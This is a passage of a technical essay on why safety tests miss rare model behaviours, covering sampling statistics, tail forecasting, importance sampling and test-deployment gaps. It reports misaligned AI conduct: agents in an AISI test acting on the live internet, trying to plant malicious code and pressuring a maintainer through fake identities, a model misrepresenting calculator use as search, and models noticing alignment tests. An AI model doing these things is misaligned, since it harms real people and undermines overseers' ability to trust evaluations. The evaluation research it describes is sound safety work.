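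One supporter described an RLHF model as an agent that lives in the world of the base model and has a limited budget for changing it. Training multiplies the base model's probability for each response by some factor $f$, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log f$ over the trained model's responses. In this analogy, $\log f$ shows where the agent uses its budget.

Critics replied that both methods produce a probability distribution over text, and that pretraining is a way of imitating agents. They also pointed to text-davinci-002, which had collapsed badly even though its training on highly rated samples was closer to conditioning than to reinforcement learning. The supporter suggested that training on a model's own rated samples might amount to a step of reinforcement learning. A critic thought excessive fine-tuning was a more likely cause.

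How strongly a method selects matters more than what it is called. Korbak and colleagues proved that the ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty is also a conditioned distribution. Conditioning on an event that has probability $P$ under the base model moves the distribution by exactly $\log(1/P)$ nats. Accepting only the best 1% of responses moves it by 4.6 nats, and accepting only the best one in a million moves it by 13.8. Conditioning therefore limits the narrowing only if the condition is mild, and like RLHF it can favour a judge's mistakes.

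### Evidence of changed dispositions

A disposition is a tendency that persists whichever character the prompt evokes. Researchers could look for one by having a base model and its post-trained version play the same characters in the same format. If post-training only selected the Assistant, the two models should behave alike when the prompt specifies another character. A tendency that appears across many characters in the post-trained model, but not in the base model, would be good evidence of a changed disposition.

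The coin-flip experiment comes close to this, because both models continued the same text outside the Assistant's part. A useful follow-up would be to ask for random numbers in the voices of many different characters, which neither Ansari nor Jang and colleagues did. If a post-trained model favoured 17 when writing as a pirate, a physicist and a child, and its base model did not, selection of the Assistant couldn't fully explain the narrowing.

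Evidence from inside the network would also help, especially a feature that is absent from the base model and whose removal stops the behaviour in every role. A new feature alone isn't enough, since it might only add detail to the Assistant persona.

The answer affects what overseers need to examine. If the Assistant persona explains nearly all behaviour, they can concentrate on its traits and the situations that change them. If training has altered wider dispositions, they also need to test the model in other roles, in plain text and in long tasks with tools. Monitoring for familiar traits would also be less reliable. In the Olympics example, a monitor that looks for signs that a character is lying could find none, because Bob doesn't know the answer.

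## Why tests miss rare behaviours that deployment reveals

Testers can sample only a limited number of responses before release, while users may generate billions afterwards. Whether testers see a rare failure depends on how many responses they sample, how they spread those samples across prompts, and how closely the test resembles real use.

### What a clean test proves

If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent samples, the chance that none of them shows it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a test without failures:

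$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand clean samples therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The earlier limit of 0.37% for He and colleagues' 800 clean responses comes from the same rule. Testers need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once.

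Models produce far more outputs in deployment than in testing. By mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would appear 2,500 times a day. A test of 10,000 samples that found no failures would be compatible with as many as 750,000 failures a day.

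The $3/n$ rule assumes that samples are independent and that testers choose prompts the way users do. Repeating prompts makes the samples dependent if some prompts are much more dangerous than others.

### Rare outputs and rare inputs

Suppose two models each fail once in 10,000 responses on average. Model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every prompt. Model B always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. In the variance identity, all the variance in Model A's failures is within prompts, and all the variance in Model B's is between prompts. The table shows the chance that a tester with 10,000 samples finds at least one failure.

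| How the tester uses 10,000 samples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, once each | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 times each | 63% | 10% |
| 100 prompts, 100 times each | 63% | 1% |

For Model A, only the total number of samples matters, so the chance is always $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$. For Model B, sampling the same prompt again doesn't change the chance, which is $1 - 0.9999^{1{,}000}$ with 1,000 prompts. The $n$ in the $3/n$ rule for Model B is therefore the number of different prompts, not the number of responses.

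Sharpening pushes a model towards Model B. Suppose that each prompt has one good and one bad response, and that training raises their probabilities to the tenth power and rescales them to sum to one. If the model starts as Model A, the bad response becomes so unlikely that nobody will ever see it.

Real models are less uniform. Suppose instead that the bad response has a probability of 60% on one prompt in 10,000 and 0.004% on all the others, which again averages 1 in 10,000. After sharpening, its probability is 98% on the bad prompt and practically zero elsewhere. The average failure rate has hardly changed, at 0.98 in 10,000, but the model is now almost the same as Model B. If a tester samples 1,000 prompts ten times each, sharpening reduces the chance of finding a failure from 39% to 10%.

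Model B's failures are easier to deal with once someone finds them. The developer can reproduce a failure every time, vary the wording to see what causes it, and check with a single sample whether a fix works on that prompt. With Model A, sending the same prompt another 1,000 times would have only a 10% chance of reproducing the failure, and showing that a fix had lowered the rate would take about 30,000 samples without a failure. But a fix for Model B may cover only the reported prompt, and an attacker who finds a bad prompt can rely on it every time.

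### Forecasting the worst prompts from a small test

Testers can learn more from each prompt if they measure how likely it is to produce a harmful response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that produces a harmful response once in 1,000 samples is much more likely to fail than one that does so once in a billion, even if a tester who samples each prompt once sees no failure from either. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to grow predictably as the set gets larger. They use this pattern to forecast, from a much smaller test, how likely the worst prompts in a deployment are to produce harmful responses.

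The method first converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. At high scores, the method assumes that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest of many random values tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three distributions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which

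$$S(\psi) = 1 - \exp\!\big(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/s}\big) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/s}$$

when $\psi$ is large, with $\mu$ and $s$ setting its location and spread. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope $-1/s$. Jones and colleagues offer only an informal reason for expecting this distribution and not one of the other two, so the case for the method rests mainly on how well its forecasts do.

One prompt in $n$ scores above the level at which $S = 1/n$. Solving for that level and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast:

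$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}\big)$$

The researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of $n$.

This means that $-\log Q_p(n)$ shrinks by the same factor whenever $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. $-\log Q_p(n)$ has then shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in $n$, the worst prompt in 10,000 should produce the behaviour about once in 460 samples, the worst in 100,000 about once in 60, and the worst in a million about once in 15.

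### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers then computed the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, or with a key word from it. They could do this directly, without sampling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

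They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for larger sets, with up to 90,000 queries for the worst-prompt forecasts and 500,000 for the overall risk. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and, for comparison, a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

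| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, sampling each query once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for forecasts based on the normal distribution. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

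A model can give the same harmful information in many different sentences, so the researchers also counted any response that contained the key word. They sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would produce nothing worse than the worst query in the test. When the highest elicitation probability passed 50% only in the larger set of queries, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

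The other main experiment varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a particular job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts in a range of tones, for fields such as sales and medicine. Under each one, the tested model answered multiple-choice questions that gave it a chance to gain power, avoid a shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on a normal distribution. When no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points. Developers most need a forecast in these cases.

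The simulated deployments were up to 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues did not check whether the line extends to billions of queries. A forecast based on ten scores is also noisy, and the method does not estimate its own uncertainty. Most importantly, the method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers would violate this assumption.

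### When the highest scores give no warning

Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, a small test may contain no example of the most dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, created such a case by telling Qwen3-0.6B to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line through the highest test scores reflected ordinary prompts, so its forecasts were too low for the attacks.

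The same error appeared on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took conversations marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts for the worst prompt were too low for all eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested (270 million to 32 billion parameters).

The method fails completely on a strict version of Model B, because every prompt but one in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of zero. Sharpening can cause a milder form of the problem. In the example with one good and one bad response, raising the probabilities to the tenth power multiplies $-\log p$ by about ten as long as the bad response is unlikely, which moves the line without changing its slope. But where the two responses are equally likely, they stay equally likely after sharpening, while extending the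 line gives the bad one a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so the forecast is wrong for the prompts that matter. Sharpening also makes most elicitation probabilities too small to measure by sampling, so testers would need the model's exact probabilities.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training cut the squared error of Qwen3-0.6B's forecasts by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model otherwise. Goodhart's law still applies, because a model could learn to use an offensive word later in its reply instead of at the start.

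### How test settings differ from deployment

Sampling temperature affects which failures testers can see. At temperature zero, a model gives its most likely answer, so testers will find Model B's failures if they try the right prompts but will never see Model A's. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five post-trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For three of these models, the table shows how many requests received at least one harmful response.

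| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 samples at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Despite the narrowing, these models still have many failures like Model A's. A language model judged the responses, 10,000 per request. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests. The figure for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo 3's answers.

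Other differences between tests and deployment are harder to remove than a difference in temperature. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reuse de-identified conversations with an earlier OpenAI model to make tests more like deployment. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and use another model to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they run the same checks on real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

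The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much bigger and involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as how the software sampled from the model. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though users' conversations had changed between releases. A developer who tests the right model on realistic prompts can therefore still badly underestimate a behaviour if the test environment differs from the real one.

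Older tests made of deliberately difficult prompts predicted changes between releases less well than the simulation did. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the tests predicted the direction of the change 7 times and the simulation 12 times. However, the simulation's rate forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed.

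Models can also notice that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The format often revealed that a transcript came from a test, for instance when a question looked like an exam question.

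A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. But in tests for scheming, 27% of GPT-5.2's written reasoning samples referred to a possible evaluation of its alignment, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, taking more samples from the same test will make the result more precise but won't stop it from being misleading.

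Even with realistic prompts, a test can miss rare behaviours because its sample is too small. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, a behaviour at that rate would appear 12,500 times a day. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

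Long agent runs widen the gap between testing and deployment because each run offers many chances to fail. An agent with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step has about a 5% chance of taking at least one such action in 500 steps. In practice, each step affects the later ones, and tests that score a single reply miss this. Simulating whole runs is difficult because the agent's actions change files and websites, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

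### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In July 2026, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across serious misbehaviour that was not rare. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of these runs (8%), agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

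AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

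At a rate of 21%, ten independent runs would have a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. But the 122 runs were not fully independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The runs therefore provide less information about the true rate than 122 independent runs would.

The setting had a large effect. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both conditions differ from how the public can use these models. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say how likely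 the behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

AISI discovered the behaviour only because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test. Without such monitoring, testers can miss even a common behaviour. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar actions that nobody noticed.

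## Methods for sampling and estimating rare behaviours

Measuring the rate of a one-in-a-million behaviour to within about 10% takes around 100 million ordinary samples. Few testers can draw that many for one prompt, let alone for thousands of prompts. Researchers have adapted methods from physics and finance that estimate small probabilities from far fewer samples. Most of these methods sample from a model that shows the behaviour often, then correct for the difference between that model and the one being tested.

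### Importance sampling

Suppose a tester wants to know the probability $P$ that a target model $p$ gives a harmful response to a certain prompt. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. In importance sampling, the tester draws $k$ responses from another model $q$, the sampling model, which gives harmful responses more often. The estimate weights each harmful response by how likely the target was to write it, relative to the sampling model:

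$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

If the sampling model writes a response 1,000 times as often as the target does, each copy counts as a thousandth of a response. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, because the sampling model's probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, h(y)\right] = \sum_y q(y)\, \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, h(y) = \sum_y p(y)\, h(y) = P$$

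This works for any sampling model that gives some probability to every harmful response the target could produce. The choice of sampling model affects only how much the estimate varies between runs, but that variation can be very large.

In this example, the target model responds harmfully once in 10,000 samples. A fifth of these responses state the harmful information plainly, and the rest present it as fiction. The table compares two sampling models.

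| Response | Target | Well-matched model | Weight | Poorly matched model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Harmful, as fiction | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.001% | 8 |
| Safe | 99.99% | 50% | not counted | about 50% | not counted |

With the well-matched model, half the responses are harmful and each harmful one counts as 0.0002, so the estimate averages 0.0001, the true value. With 100 responses, the standard error is about 10% of that value. Direct sampling would need a million responses to be as precise.

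The poorly matched model also responds harmfully half the time, but almost always plainly. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the 100 responses include no harmful fiction, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the truth. In the remaining run, one piece of fiction adds 8/100 to the estimate, raising it to 800 times the truth. The average over all runs is still correct, but a tester who does one run will almost certainly underestimate the risk. The tester would see no sign of the error, because a typical run contains many harmful responses and their weights are all alike. If the sampling model never wrote harmful fiction, even unlimited samples would not correct the error.

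Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{P}) = \frac{P^2}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of the sampling model's responses that are harmful. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far its mix of harmful responses differs from the target's, and is zero when the two match. Both models in the table have $r = 0.5$, but $\chi^2$ is zero for the well-matched one and about 32,000 for the other. With the poorly matched model, a standard error of 10% would take 6.4 million responses, more than direct sampling would. A useful sampling model therefore has to misbehave both often and in the same ways as the target.

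### Estimates for harmful requests

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests described earlier. In 10,000 direct samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Olmo 3 7B to 17.9%. The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B when there were few samples per request, but to more requests when there were over 1,000.

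Sampling on this scale takes over three million responses per model. To reduce this number, Angell and colleagues made a sampling model by shifting the target's internal activations so that it refused less often. They kept it close to the target by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by using the target to generate everything after the opening tokens. Blending limits the weights. If the target supplies half the blend, no token can be more than twice as likely under the target as under the blend, so ten blended tokens can produce a weight of at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Tokens that the target generates alone leave the weight unchanged.

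The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Angell and colleagues also tested it on sycophancy and invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each, and it worked for both. It helped most when the behaviour was rare.

The comparison becomes weak for the rarest answers. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference value is very imprecise. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far below the rates they could check. If the sampling model missed the target's usual way of answering such a request, the true rate could be much higher.

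Rewording a request greatly changed the estimates. Grok 3, a model from xAI, wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Direct sampling of 100 requests, with 100 samples each, also showed a large effect. The share of requests that received a harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate. Choosing the worst of 25 wordings makes the difference larger, but a user who keeps rephrasing a question also selects among wordings. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to the same request worded differently.

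Estimating harmful-answer rates for many wordings of a request is more useful than estimating the rate for one. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the worst harmful-answer rate among the remaining 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both groups included paraphrases of the same request, which made the test easier than predicting responses to entirely new requests. Jones and colleagues' forecasts could use estimates across many wordings instead of the probability of one fixed harmful sentence.

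### How judge errors affect the counts

Angell and colleagues used a small model as a judge to score answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A few false alarms could inflate these counts. They acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes but do not measure how often.

Their results put a rough limit on how much the judge's errors could inflate these figures. Suppose the judge wrongly flags safe answers at random, at the same rate for every model. Even if every flag on Olmo 3's answers were wrong, that rate would be only about 2 in 100,000, which is enough to produce the 17.9%. At that rate, about 68% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B would still have received a truly harmful answer, compared with the reported 74%.

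However, the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'. One of Llama's answers, about fake passports, opened with a warning that they are illegal and then offered general steps for educational purposes. It scored exactly 0.75. If many of the flagged answers were this close to the threshold, a slightly stricter definition of harm could lower the count substantially.

False alarms can distort importance sampling estimates even more. In the earlier example, the well-matched model gives a safe response half the time, while the target does so almost always, so a safe response has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in a run of 100, that error adds about 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true probability.

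Testers can reduce false alarms with little extra work by having a second judge recheck only the flagged responses. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) did this for two behaviours and counted a response only if both judges flagged it. Rechecking doesn't recover harmful responses that the first judge missed, so it can make the estimate too low.

### Rare inputs instead of rare outputs

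In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how often a model would choose a particular rare token when given inputs drawn at random from a known distribution. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the input was the only source of randomness.

One group of methods applies importance sampling to inputs, searching for text that leads the model to produce a given rare token. Another splits each of the model's internal activations into a part that makes the token more likely and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, but the method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is often untrue.

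In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The input searches often found no text that produced the token, so they returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The reference values were also uncertain, because they came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times.

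Estimates of zero also cause trouble for evaluation. The scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used becomes infinite at zero, so they first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite:

$$B(P, \hat{P}) = \int_{P}^{\hat{P}} (t - P)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for a zero estimate finite, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible and $\alpha = 1.5$, underestimating by a factor of ten gets the same penalty as overestimating by a factor of ten. At $\alpha = 2$, the penalty for the underestimate is almost five times as large as for the overestimate.

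The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. Parulekar and Liu's method moves a population of activations towards the target token in stages, keeping the closest at each stage. It estimates the token's probability by multiplying together the shares kept, so keeping half at each of 20 stages gives about one in a million. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, this method beat recombination on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised more, recombination did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, since a false alarm means more testing while an underestimate could mean releasing a dangerous model.

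### Retraining a copy or continuing partial responses

Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the behaviour to build its sampling model, and these can be hard to find when the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training a copy of the target model to produce a measurable signal that tends to accompany the behaviour. For instance, if the concern is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the deletion command alone. A second term in the training objective penalises the copy for diverging too far from the target.

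They tested this method, Iterative Unalignment, on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The tests covered more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events that depended on whether certain tokens appeared and had probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such rare events fell within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. This is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect that a fix has halved the rate.

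The signal has to cover every important way the behaviour can happen. If it is too broad, the copy wastes samples on harmless responses, which the final check discards. Training on a signal that is too narrow can make the copy rarely produce some harmful responses, as in the poorly matched model. The penalty doesn't bring them back, and their absence can't be detected from the weights seen in training.

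*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the unmodified target model. The method starts many responses and pauses them at set points. It uses the target's internal activations to estimate how likely each partial response is to end in the behaviour, and groups the responses by that estimate. It then copies the more promising ones, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

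Suppose 100 partial responses each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look risky. The method might continue 50 copies from the risky group, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 from the rest, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five of the risky copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimate is $5 \times 0.0004$, or 0.2%.

The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the responses, so a poor guide only wastes samples. Liu and colleagues report that the method is more efficient than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. Unlike importance sampling, it doesn't depend on a second model's coverage, but it can only copy partial responses that the target model has already produced.

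### How realistic the samples are

Testers often want to know what a rare behaviour looks like as well as how often it occurs. Xun and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, compared methods for generating realistic examples. To know what real examples looked like, they sampled one billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, with 50 million for each of 20 user prompts. They used simple text rules to label seven behaviours, including profanity, switching to Chinese characters and mentioning goblins. From these they built 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a behaviour whose probability was between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

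Each method had to produce a sampler that showed the behaviour at least 10% of the time. Xun and colleagues then measured the KL divergence between the sampler's examples and the real ones in both directions. One direction penalises a sampler for missing real kinds of example, and the other penalises it for producing examples that the target would hardly ever write.

No method was both faithful and light on compute. Prompting and steering improved little beyond about 100,000 inferences (one inference is generating or scoring one response). Fine-tuning on real examples overtook them after about a million inferences and kept improving. Five more elaborate training methods from earlier research did not clearly beat fine-tuning at the same number of inferences.

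When Qwen swore while explaining "get sandbagged", it usually still tried to define the phrase, while the steered model produced gibberish containing a swear word. Steering also never reached the 10% threshold on nine of the 21 tasks, including all the goblin tasks. Blending a sampler with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, brought the sampler's examples closer to the real ones for every method the researchers blended.

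Unfaithful samplers also gave poor estimates. With 960 samples each, the best prompting methods were wrong by a factor of about 20 to 90 on average, and most large errors were underestimates. Fine-tuning with the largest budget, about four million inferences, reduced the error to a factor of four. But a run of that size needs about three million ordinary samples to find its training examples. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, those samples contain about 30 examples of the behaviour, and counting them gives the rate to within about 18%. At these rates, fine-tuning is useful for producing more examples of a behaviour, but not for estimating how common it is.

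Prompting and steering also produced unrealistic examples with two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Every method did worse on longer responses than on the main tasks. Xun and colleagues tested this by allowing the small model up to 2,048 tokens instead of 50, and using judges to look for encouragement of suicide or claims to have a physical body.

### What narrowing does to these methods

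Narrowing by post-training would cause importance sampling little trouble if every harmful response earned the same low reward. The tilted distribution would make all these responses rarer by the same factor and leave their relative probabilities as they were in the base model, so the base model would be an excellent sampling model. In the earlier example, training reduced a behaviour from 1% to 3.4 in a million. Measuring the new rate to within 10% would take about 30 million samples from the trained model, but only about 10,000 from the base model.

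In practice, reward models score some harmful responses higher than others, and strong optimisation magnifies the differences. The harmful responses that remain are mostly those the reward model failed to recognise, such as dangerous instructions disguised as fiction. Sampling from a base model, or from a model altered to refuse less, may produce blunter answers and miss these. Strong narrowing therefore makes underestimates more likely. It also increases the computation needed to fine-tune on real examples, because finding each one takes $1/P$ ordinary samples.

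The effectiveness of Weighted Ensemble sampling depends on where in the response the narrowing occurs. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million because it must pass six points, each with a 1 in 10 chance. About 100 of a thousand partial responses will pass the first point, and the method can copy those and continue. But if the first token alone has a probability of one in a million, there is only a 0.1% chance that any of the thousand begins with it. Post-trained models often concentrate their probability most strongly at the start of a response, so a strong tendency to open with a refusal could leave the method with nothing useful to copy.

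When a model gives nearly the same response every time it receives a given prompt, sampling more responses to that prompt reveals little, and the remaining risk depends on which prompts users send. Wu and Hilton's methods address this situation, but they have worked only for single tokens in very small models. Developers of chat assistants currently have to estimate the risk for each prompt in a broad, realistic set.

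### Long agent tasks and unanticipated behaviours

Long tasks make importance weights unstable because the weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, and an agent may write many thousands of tokens. If the sampling model gives each token of a harmful run a probability only 1% lower than the target model does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is already about 23,000.

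The agent's surroundings are harder to handle in practice than in the mathematics. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their estimator to conversations with a simulated user. The user's probabilities cancel from the weights, as would those of websites and software tools. But the tester still needs simulated users and tools that respond realistically. To continue several copies of a half-finished run, the tester must also restore every file and account to its state at that point, which is possible in a closed test environment but not on the live internet.

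Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason step by step, and the Iterative Unalignment results come from models much smaller than the ones used in today's agents. Most of these methods also need the target model's weights or exact token probabilities. Outside testers usually have neither for the leading commercial models, so only the developers could apply these methods to those models.

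All of these methods also require testers to define a behaviour before estimating its probability. Weighted Ensemble sampling is the most flexible, because testers can relabel finished responses under a new definition without biasing the estimate. Xun and colleagues released their billion responses partly so that others could look for new behaviours in them. By contrast, a model altered to show one behaviour may hardly ever show another. Someone still has to notice a new kind of failure, by reading transcripts or monitoring real use, before anyone can estimate how often it happens.

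## Many copies of one narrowed model

A popular assistant runs as many thousands of copies at once, all with the same weights, so every copy has the same faults. The copies don't have to fail on the same occasions, because each copy's answer depends partly on chance. Narrowing removes much of that chance, which makes the copies more likely to fail together.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

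Two copies that receive the same prompt draw their responses independently from one output distribution. Across many prompts their errors are still correlated, because a prompt that is hard for one copy is equally hard for the other. As before, let $p$ be the probability of an error on a given prompt and $m$ its average over all prompts. Both copies err on a randomly chosen prompt with probability $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$, so the covariance of their errors is $\mathbb{E}[p^2] - m^2$, which equals $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. Dividing by the variance of one copy's errors gives their correlation:

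$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}$$

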